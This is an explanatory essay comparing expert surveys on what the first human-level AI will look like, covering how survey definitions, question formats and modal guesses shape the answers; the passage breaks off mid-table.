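# Expert surveys on the form of the first human-level AI

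## Surveys of AI researchers and the terms they use

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 experts in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from AI systems, for their modal guess of what the first human-level AI (HLAI) would look like. A modal guess is the single outcome a person thinks most likely, which may have only a 30% chance if they spread the remaining probability over a dozen alternatives. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) uses HLAI to mean a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human.

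Researchers have polled each other about the future of AI for more than fifty years, mostly about dates. The earliest poll listed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. Two people can agree on a date, such as 2040, and still expect human-level AI to take quite different forms. McLean asks about that form, including what kind of system it will be, how its makers will build and train it, and what it will do well and badly.

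### The technical terms

Nearly every answer to the question takes today's AI systems as its point of comparison, so it helps to know what those are.

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Software sets the weights during training by feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers, and it has dominated AI research since the early 2010s.

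The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and a mechanism called attention lets it process each token in relation to the others in a passage, so it can represent "bank" differently next to "river" and next to "loan". A large language model (LLM) is a very large transformer that developers train mainly to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. Here the term includes models that also handle images and sound. McLean's standard example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

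Reinforcement learning is a different way of training, in which the system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, first learned from human games and then used reinforcement learning to improve by playing against itself. Developers of LLMs use reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage, for instance to reward answers that people prefer or solutions that a program can check.

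An LLM alone takes in text and returns text. Scaffolding is ordinary software around the LLM that feeds its output back to it as new input, lets it run code or search the web, stores its notes, and keeps the loop going until the task is finished. AutoGPT, released in 2023, was an early and rather clumsy example.

Scaling means keeping the same methods but building systems with what the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) calls "ever more compute and ever more data", where compute is the amount of calculation. AI100 convenes a panel of experts every five years, and *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel thinks scaling is running into limits on both compute and data. The panel also thinks the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference-time compute, which means letting a finished model calculate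 for longer before it answers. This complicates comparisons between surveys a little. Someone who expected "a scaled-up LLM" in 2023 probably pictured a bigger network with more training text, whereas the same words in 2026 may well include a lot of reinforcement learning and long stretches of reasoning when the model is used.

In symbolic AI, the older tradition, programmers write down explicit facts and logical rules, and the program derives conclusions from them. If the program goes wrong, someone can in principle find the faulty rule. Errors are harder to trace in a neural network because what it has learned is spread over billions of weights. Some researchers expect a hybrid, with a neural network for perception and language and a symbolic part for strict reasoning. Symbolic AI and deep learning are both paradigms, meaning families of methods that dominate research for a time. Much of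 the disagreement about the form of HLAI is over whether the present paradigm will last long enough to produce it.

### Why the form matters

AI safety researchers can experiment only on existing systems, and their findings help with the first human-level AI only to the extent that it resembles those systems.

Some safety work depends more than other work on the first human-level AI resembling current models. Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a network produce its answers. They developed many of their methods on transformers, so they could keep most of their tools if the system were a bigger transformer, but might have to start again if it had a symbolic core. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is useful only while the model reasons in words. Black-box evaluations, which test behaviour and ignore the internals, should be less affected by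 a change of architecture. Some policy proposals also depend on the system's form. For example, a rule that singles out the largest training runs will cover the dangerous system only if building it takes an unusually large training run.

Two of McLean's interviewees thought that safety researchers should focus on the current paradigm, however likely it is to produce HLAI. Researchers can study LLMs now and see how things might go wrong, but they can't study a future paradigm or predict how to prepare for one. McLean compares the current paradigm to a truck careening towards you, which is the danger you can see even though heart disease may be more likely to kill you.

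If they are right, the question of form matters less than it first seems, because a safety researcher would run the same experiments whether the estimate was 30% or 70%. The estimate would still affect how far to trust the results and whether to fund theoretical work that assumes no particular architecture. The main question is whether anyone can do useful work on a kind of system that does not exist yet.

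### Four ways of asking

The biggest surveys are mass questionnaires. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its subject as when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences will be. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the procedure for the third round. The team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). It first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003, offering payment to only one, and after comparing the response rates it offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

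Surveys this large can measure the effects of question wording and changes in opinion over time, which a small survey cannot do. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different wordings of the same question, so any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the wording. It has also kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016, so answers from different years can be compared.

Its method of combining answers suits dates particularly well. Half of the people who get a date question name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and the other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way each person supplies three points. The analysts fit a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution), F_i(t), which gives person i's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

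F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Answers about form can't be summarized this way, because there is no midpoint between a scaled-up LLM and a logic-based system. To ask thousands of people about form, researchers have to write a list of answers beforehand, and respondents who think the list is wrong have no way to say so. Grace describes a partial remedy in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology. The team has test respondents explain aloud how they interpret each question, then revises the wording.

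A targeted expert survey questions groups chosen for their expertise or their views. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four such groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They expected the philosophers to be critical of large claims and the AGI researchers to be committed to the goal of building AGI, and the design let them check whether the groups' answers differed accordingly. This approach produces small samples; the Greek group, for example, returned 26 replies.

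Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options, including artificial neural networks, logic-based systems, whole brain emulation (reproducing the workings of an actual brain in software) and methods "currently completely unknown". The question was partly meant to get respondents thinking about what such a machine would involve before they estimated when it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to know whether people who favoured a given approach expected a different date. They attached little importance to the particular options.

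The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its whole community for a longer report. A panel of 24 researchers led by Francesca Rossi, then the society's president, worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey received 475 replies. About 20% of respondents were students, and 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, compared with 19% for corporate research (AAAI, 2025). One question, highlighted by the technology site TechSpot, was how likely it is that adding computing power and data to current models will lead to AGI. The question concerns the form of AGI rather than when it will arrive. Because it is closed, it gets a clear position on one claim from every respondent, but it doesn't show what those who reject the claim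 expect instead.

McLean used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a standard list of questions but can rephrase them, follow up, or let the conversation move to a more useful topic. He hoped to reach ideas too ill-defined or intuitive for the format of earlier surveys. Interviewees often told him that his definition was dumb and answered a question they liked more. A web form would have recorded these responses as ordinary answers or blanks. Interviewees also gave reasons for their views, which are most of what an outsider can evaluate in a dispute about the form of the first human-level AI.

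Interviews are a weak way to count opinions. McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so "seven people held this view" means that at least seven did, and the other ten may not have been asked. The wording of his questions also changed as the interviews went on. He chose the 17 participants for variety of opinion and background, for seniority, and for being easy to reach. The participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* include staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, university researchers, and an organiser of the campaign to pause AI development. Nine of the interviews date from February 2024 and one from as early as March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out.

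The last type of survey is the standing forecasting panel, in which the same people are surveyed repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans monthly rounds through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give reasons for their numerical forecasts, and wherever possible the questions are ones that later events can settle.

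Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked against later results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after that round of the survey closed. A forecast about the form of the first HLAI can't be checked until one exists, and even then people may disagree about whether it counts as "an LLM with tweaks". Researchers can study form indirectly by asking a panel narrower questions that will have answers in a year or two. For instance, LEAP has asked its members to list the cognitive limitations of AI and has built a forecasting question from the most common replies.

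### The surveys side by side

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, so the opinions in it were well over a year old when they appeared. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

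| Survey | Fieldwork | Who received the questions | Respondents | Format | Form or dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Four chosen groups, 549 people | 170 | Online questionnaire | Both: a menu of 17 approaches, then dates |
| AI Impacts, first survey | 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning venues | 352 | Mass questionnaire | Dates, pace and consequences |
| AI Impacts, second survey | 2022 | Authors at two machine-learning venues | 738 | Mass questionnaire | Dates, pace and consequences |
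| AI Impacts, third survey | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Mass questionnaire | Mainly dates, with some questions on the nature of future systems |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey (from Portfolio) | December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 | Mass questionnaire | Mainly dates, with some questions on the nature of future systems |
| McLean | March 2023 – February 2024 | AI safety experts | 17 | Semi-structured interview | Both: form first, then dates |
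| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | The AAAI community | 475 | Questionnaire for a panel report | Form: whether scaling current approaches leads to AGI |
| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Standing forecasting panel | Mainly capabilities and effects by given years |

The later AI Impacts surveys go somewhat beyond dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the third survey, also covers predictions about the nature of advanced systems. One question was whether users of a typical leading system in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for its choices. This concerns a property of the system, and people who expect very different architectures could give the same answer.

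Each result from an AI Impacts survey also comes from fewer people than the survey's total number of respondents. To fit in more questions, the team shows most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered a question about when HLMI would arrive, and 774 answered a similar one about the automation of all occupations.

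## What counts as human-level, and how the definition moves the answer

McLean's definition of human-level AI (HLAI) covers only cognitive tasks, so a system without a physical body could meet it. AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, which on a literal reading includes plumbing and surgery. Someone who expects software to master office work long before robots master plumbing would give the two milestones different dates and might describe quite different machines.

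### The definitions side by side

McLean's definition requires HLAI only to be cheaper than people, whereas HLMI must also do the work better. HLMI also includes work that no one will pay for. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a juror, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. It also asks them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

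AI Impacts defines full automation of labour (FAOL) in terms of occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The machines need not exist yet, as long as someone could build them. The juror exception and the instruction about feasibility still apply.

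Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than by whether it matches a list of human skills. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told McLean that he preferred to think about the first AI useful enough to greatly change the situation from a safety perspective. His example was a system that speeds up AI research and development by 15 or 20 times.

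| Term | What the AI must do | Must it be cheaper than people? | Feasible, built or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLAI (McLean) | Roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks | Yes | Not specified |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | Feasible |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes | Feasible |
| Transformative AI (Greenblatt) | Greatly change the safety situation, for example by speeding up AI research 15 or 20 times | No | Not specified, though a large effect suggests that people are using it |

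### Complaints about McLean's definition

McLean's interviewees complained most often about the 100% threshold. An AI system may be far better than people at many important tasks and still fail at a few odd ones, and on a strict reading those few could delay the milestone for years. The word "roughly" leaves some room, but it's unclear whether 95% would be enough.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought the bar was far too high for the label "human-level", because no human can do anywhere near 100% of cognitive tasks. A good tax lawyer, for example, usually can't design a bridge. McLean's definition in effect compares one AI system with the whole workforce, specialist by specialist, and so does HLMI. Turner's objection to the name is a good one, but respondents can still estimate when a system will match the whole workforce.

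David Krueger, a machine learning academic, was concerned that what counts as "economically valuable" would keep changing, since HLAI would change the economy and therefore what people pay for. Once a machine does a task for almost nothing, the task may stop being worth much, while people earn their living from whatever machines still do badly. The definition could then become harder to meet as AI improves. A list of tasks fixed in a given year would avoid this problem, but it would still include work that nobody wants any more.

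Greenblatt and Turner both doubt that the first HLAI is the right system to ask about. Greenblatt's research accelerator could arrive well before anything meets McLean's bar, in which case the situation will already have changed a lot by the time HLAI appears. Turner expects the first AI that could cause an existential catastrophe to come some time after HLAI and to be the first highly agentic system, meaning one that plans and acts towards goals over many steps. They could both be right, with large changes starting before the first HLAI and the existential threat arriving after it.

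Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out that asking for the date of HLAI is ambiguous. Developers might first build it in one year, deploy it widely in another, and see it transform the world in a third. These could be several years apart, as were the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and the discovery of everything it could do. AI Impacts avoids some of this ambiguity by asking about feasibility. In its questions on single tasks, a task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone can become feasible before anyone has built the system.

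### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Respondents got one of the two questions at random, so chance differences between the groups can hardly explain the 69-year gap.

The gap also goes in the wrong direction. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Let T be the year in which machines can do every task and J the year in which they can do every job. J can't be later than T, so for any year t:

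P(J ≤ t) ≥ P(T ≤ t)

A consistent forecaster would therefore expect FAOL no later than HLMI. AI Impacts has found the opposite every time.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which adds that the researchers who ran the survey still find the size of the gap unclear and think the different definitions and question wordings may explain part of it. They said much the same about 2023, when they listed several possible causes.

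One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or bans on research. They would have had to allow for a great deal. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original method and got a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051, by which time the HLMI forecast had already passed 50%. If the two events are really the same, then roughly:

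P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ P(no major disruption by 2051) × P(HLMI by 2051 without disruption)

If the left side is 0.2 and the last term is at least 0.5, the chance of no major disruption is at most 40%, so respondents would need to have thought it at least 60% likely that something would seriously disrupt science within 28 years. Some people believe this, but it seems too gloomy to be the main explanation.

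Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. Someone who has just put a late date on the hardest job they can think of will naturally put FAOL at least that late. The people who got the HLMI question did not do this exercise, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the ones hardest to automate. This explanation seems the most promising, and if it's right, the later date may be the better considered one.

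The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests two more explanations for the gap, based on experience testing the questions. One is that respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The survey's other results don't fit this very well. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and sport (39). The manual trades are not in the top five. Respondents also expected that in 17 years AI would be able to wire a new house, and that in 19 it would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. AI researchers may overestimate how hard their own work is, but the gap comes from the same people's answers.

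The preprint also suggests that respondents took FAOL to require adoption, despite AI Impacts' instruction to consider only feasibility. This is easy to believe, since even specialists read it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes FAOL as a milestone that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Taken literally, the two forecasts are an odd combination. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations, including two in which AIs are doing the AI research.

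AI Impacts could separate these explanations with further random assignment, for instance by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about particular jobs. Until then, it's safest to assume that several of the explanations contribute.

The gap is also much smaller at low probabilities. The 2023 forecast reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. In Adamczewski's rerun, the 80% dates are 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. He found that opinion on FAOL splits into two camps, with many respondents giving it almost no chance by 2100 and many others thinking it nearly certain by then. The average of the two camps crosses 50% in roughly 2116, which could be true even if hardly any respondent considered that year an even bet.

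People who quote the survey mostly leave out the FAOL figure. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. McLean also quotes only the HLMI date, 2047. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its own headline date "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL.

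### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of a question also changes the forecast date. In 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years when respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and in 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

The same thing appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years away. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the question about 40 years. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of people gave 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

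Perhaps respondents take the years in the question as a hint about the sensible range, and so give a low probability for the first one. The team doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. Comparisons between surveys are more reliable, since AI Impacts uses both versions each time. Even the longer 2023 estimate, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from the 2022 survey as a whole, so respondents did expect human-level AI sooner in 2023.

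Adamczewski's reanalysis gives equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also changed the curves fitted to each person's three answers. AI Impacts uses a gamma curve, which has only two adjustable parameters and so generally can't match all three. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers, which hardly changed the combined forecast.

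Taking the median across respondents instead of the mean considerably narrows the range of dates. A minority of people with very early dates can raise the mean probability in the near future, and a minority of strong doubters can hold it down for centuries. The median is much less sensitive to either group. Adamczewski has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement, and chose it because it conveniently gives the same result whether one combines the years or the probabilities.

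Adamczewski's case for combining HLMI and FAOL is mainly practical. Most readers will remember a single number, so analysts might as well supply one that uses all the answers. One objection is that if the two groups understood their questions differently, the combined date of 2073 answers neither question. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, which also produce very different answers. This is a fair point about consistency, though those two versions at least ask about the same event. He also accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", because so much of the apparent disagreement depends on the wording. The answers do vary widely, with the middle half of his combined group putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

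### How a definition can select a form

AI Impacts measured both effects only on predicted dates, so neither is evidence that wording changes what people expect the first system to look like. But a definition can rule out some systems before anyone answers.

Physical work shows most clearly how the definition changes the answer. If the milestone requires AI to do every task humans can, the first system to reach it must be able to wire a house, so it must include robots, or at least software that controls them. An LLM that only reads and writes can't qualify. Someone who says that the first HLMI won't be a scaled-up LLM may think so only because the definition includes physical work, not because they doubt LLMs.

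The definitions also differ on cost. A lab might let a model reason for days about one research problem, because a good result is worth far more than the computing bill, but the same model might be too expensive to replace someone in a call centre. HLAI, HLMI and FAOL all require the machine to be cheaper than a person, which favours efficient designs over ones that rely on enormous amounts of computation. Greenblatt's example has no such condition.

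His bar also permits a much more uneven system, since an AI can speed up AI research without being able to cook, drive or give legal advice. There is a limit to how uneven it can be within research, however. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction p of the time that research used to need and does that part s times faster, while people do the rest at the old speed. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of:

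1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the AI's part takes no time, a 15-fold speed-up requires p to be at least 14/15, or about 93%, and a 20-fold speed-up requires 95%. Researchers could change this calculation by reorganising their work to need fewer human steps, but an AI that only writes code quickly won't be enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two of the slow parts, which are managing ambiguous goals and finding out whether a change to an algorithm has really improved a model.

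Suppose a lab builds a scaled-up LLM with scaffolding that makes AI research go 20 times faster, but the system can't control a robot and often miscounts the objects in a photograph. It is transformative AI by Greenblatt's definition. It probably fails McLean's, since counting stock is cognitive work that companies pay for, although a generous reader of "roughly 100%" might accept it. It isn't HLMI, because it fails at every physical task and at some simple mental ones. FAOL is harder to judge, because the system can't do a surgeon's job, but if it could quickly design a machine that does, someone might argue that such machines "could be built".

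A respondent who expects this system should answer "a scaled-up LLM" if asked about transformative AI. If asked about HLMI, the same respondent should describe a later, different system, quite possibly one that the first helped to design. Two people with identical expectations could therefore appear to disagree about whether LLMs lead to human-level AI because they had different milestones in mind. McLean's interviews carry some risk of this because he let participants choose which milestone to answer about, though he notes where they meant something substantially different from HLAI.

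A later milestone also leaves more time for methods to change, especially if AI is speeding up the research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. If AI research does accelerate like this, the form of the first HLMI will depend partly on what AI systems invent, and today's researchers may not know much about that.

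A narrow milestone avoids some of these difficulties. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. This milestone is fairly clear, but a system could reach it while being hopeless at everything except software, so the forecasts don't show what kind of system will be able to do the rest.

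A little direct evidence suggests that how demanding the definition is affects answers about form. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to the Romanian technology site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The French business site Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share among the same respondents rose 17 percentage points, to 69.6%, for superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts. The poll was small, though, and superintelligence is a much bigger step up from AGI than HLMI is from HLAI.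 People who answer both questions may also feel they should give a more demanding answer to the harder one.

The same poll gives weak evidence that people see research ability and general ability as separate. Playtech reports that 26.2% of respondents thought AI could already improve itself recursively, meaning that a system helps create a better version of itself, which then continues the process with little human involvement. A smaller share, 22.3%, thought AGI already exists. In a sample of 103, those shares are 27 and 23 people, so at least four respondents believed AI had reached the research milestone but not the general one.

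## What "form" covers, and what a modal guess says about it

Experts who agree on a milestone may still disagree about how to describe the system that reaches it. One might call it an LLM because its main component is a transformer, while another might call it something new because of the components around the transformer. "Form" covers at least six features, which can vary more or less independently.

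### The features that can differ

"Form" usually means how close the system will be to today's LLMs, but there is no agreed unit of closeness. McLean asked some of his interviewees how many "transformer-sized breakthroughs" they expected before HLAI, and inferred the others' answers from the conversation as a whole. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) uses the broader category of "current methods", meaning techniques that researchers already know and that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". This category is imprecise. For instance, logic-based programs are decades old, so a lab could join an LLM to a large logic engine without any new ideas and get a system very unlike GPT-4.

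The system could also be neural, symbolic or a mixture. A symbolic part is attractive because a program following sound rules of logic can only reach conclusions that follow from its premises. AAAI (2025) describes an LLM's reasoning as merely plausible, with no guarantee that it is correct. The boundaries are vague here too. An LLM that uses a calculator, or writes and runs a short program, already relies on explicit rules for part of its answer, and almost everyone would still call it an LLM. If it passed every difficult step to a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs), more people would call it a hybrid.

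Form also covers the number of components. Some LLMs already have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. David Krueger told McLean that he imagined going much further, with separate neural networks that communicate with each other and sometimes operate as one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* mentions a looser arrangement, in which broad AI comes from "stitching the parts together" after a lot of work on narrow systems that each do one kind of task.

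The number of components in a system doesn't determine whether it acts as a single agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that general AI might arrive as a collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover everything people can do without any one program pursuing long-term goals of its own. A single LLM could supply thousands of these services by handling each request separately, while a dozen networks wired together could form one agent. Whether a system is an agent matters to people who worry about AI taking control, because most of their scenarios require a system with long-term goals.

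Engineers could design the system themselves or copy it from a brain. The second route, whole brain emulation, would start with a detailed scan of one brain, so the result might have that person's memories and habits. An emulation would be a neural network in a fairly literal sense but have little in common with deep learning, because its makers would copy the connections instead of training them. Some systems would fall between the two routes, such as an engineered system that borrows an algorithm from neuroscience. People can think about these routes without having a date in mind. Bostrom, for example, wrote *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* for The Conversation while claiming no strong opinion on how long human-level AI would take.

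Finally, the system might have a body. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI sets out the hypothesis that intelligence develops as a physical body continually interacts with a real environment. Text leaves out the everyday common sense that writers assume their readers have, and passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. A robot can also try something and see what happens, which helps it learn causes and not just correlations, although, according to the chapter, a body isn't strictly necessary for this. A system may need a body to become intelligent, or only because its job is physical, like driving. Either can be true without the other. For example, a system might learn with a real or simulated robot body and then be used only to answer e-mail.

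Suppose a lab starts with a transformer trained on text and images and adds a new kind of long-term memory. A logic-based program checks the transformer's plans for contradictions. The lab offers the result as several hundred separate services, one of which operates robot arms in a chemistry laboratory.

| Feature | The imagined system | A natural description |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to today's LLMs | A transformer with a new kind of memory | An LLM with tweaks, or something new if the memory matters most |
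| Neural or symbolic | A neural network and a logic-based checker | A hybrid |
| Components | Transformer, memory and checker | Several parts |
| Agent or services | Hundreds of services with no common goal | Services |
| Engineered or copied | Engineered | The same as today's LLMs |
| Body | Robot arms, for one service only | Mostly without a body |

All of these descriptions are accurate, so in a survey that counts "LLM" against "something new", respondents could put this system in either category, depending on which feature they think of first.

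### Four ways to put the question

An open question lets respondents decide which features to talk about. McLean's standard question, for example, doesn't mention LLMs. If someone answers "a scaled-up LLM" and leaves out robots, they may think a body is unnecessary or may not have considered it, though an interviewer can ask which. Someone also has to sort the answers. McLean sorted them mainly by whether people had said "roughly" yes or "roughly" no to a scaled-up LLM with tweaks. If he had sorted them by agents and services, he might have found quite different camps.

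Respondents given a menu have to fit their expectations to someone else's list. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and they offered 17 options, which they call "an eclectic mix". That description is fair, since artificial neural networks are a kind of system, cognitive science is an academic field, and faster hardware is something almost any system could use. A respondent who foresaw the modern LLM might have ticked neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware to describe that one system. The published shares add up to about 474%, so respondents ticked nearly five options each on average.

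The ticks show which approaches people found promising, but not which one they thought most likely. Limiting people to one choice would show this, but the options would have to be mutually exclusive, and "a transformer", "a hybrid" and "a collection of services" can overlap.

On a scale question, respondents rate how likely one description is. When AAAI asked about scaling up current AI approaches to reach AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A scale records strength of opinion, which tick boxes can't. But respondents have to accept the description as written, and readers may not remember its exact wording. For example, "current AI approaches" is a wider category than LLMs, but The Decoder's headline is about language models. People also attach different numbers to the same word,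 so one person's "unlikely" may mean 10% and another's 40%.

AAAI also asked respondents what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning will require. No published answers fall between 25% and 50%, so the questionnaire probably offered steps of 25 points. It's unclear what this is a percentage of. If an LLM with hundreds of billions of weights sent every conclusion to a small proof checker, the symbolic part would be far less than 1% of the system by size, but every conclusion would depend on it.

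The remaining format asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, as AAAI did with the importance of embodiment for the future of AI research. Such questions are quick to answer and easy to repeat in later years, but respondents can only react to the statement they are given, and AAAI's was about research, not the first human-level system. Someone could agree strongly because household robots would be useful, and still expect the first AGI to have no body. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Only 31% of AAAI's respondents chose to answer the questions on embodiment, presumably those most interested in the topic.

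### What a modal guess leaves out

For a date, the mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The full distribution gives a chance for every year. There is no median form, so a survey about form has to ask for either the mode or the distribution. If p_k is the probability that a respondent gives to form k, the modal guess is the form with the largest p_k, and:

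P(modal guess is wrong) = 1 − max(p_k)

Suppose a respondent thinks the first human-level AI has a 40% chance of being an LLM with tweaks, 35% of being a new neural architecture, 15% of being a neural-symbolic hybrid and 10% of being anything else. The respondent's modal guess is the LLM with tweaks, but the respondent also thinks that guess is 60% likely to be wrong.

The modal guess also depends on how the survey divides the options, even if the respondent's beliefs stay the same. Merging the last three options into "something other than an LLM" makes that the mode, with 60%. Merging the LLM and the new architecture into "a neural network" makes that the mode, with 75%. If the LLM's 40% is split equally between a version that learns mostly from text and one that learns mostly from trial and error, the new architecture becomes the mode, with 35%.

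If all 17 of McLean's interviewees thought this, their modal guesses would favour the LLM 17 to 0, while their average probability for it would be 40%. A count of modal guesses doesn't record how likely each person thinks their answer is, so with four options, a unanimous count is compatible with any average from just over 25% to 100%.

The same respondent may even seem to change sides from one questionnaire to the next.

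| Question | The respondent's answer | What a reader might conclude |
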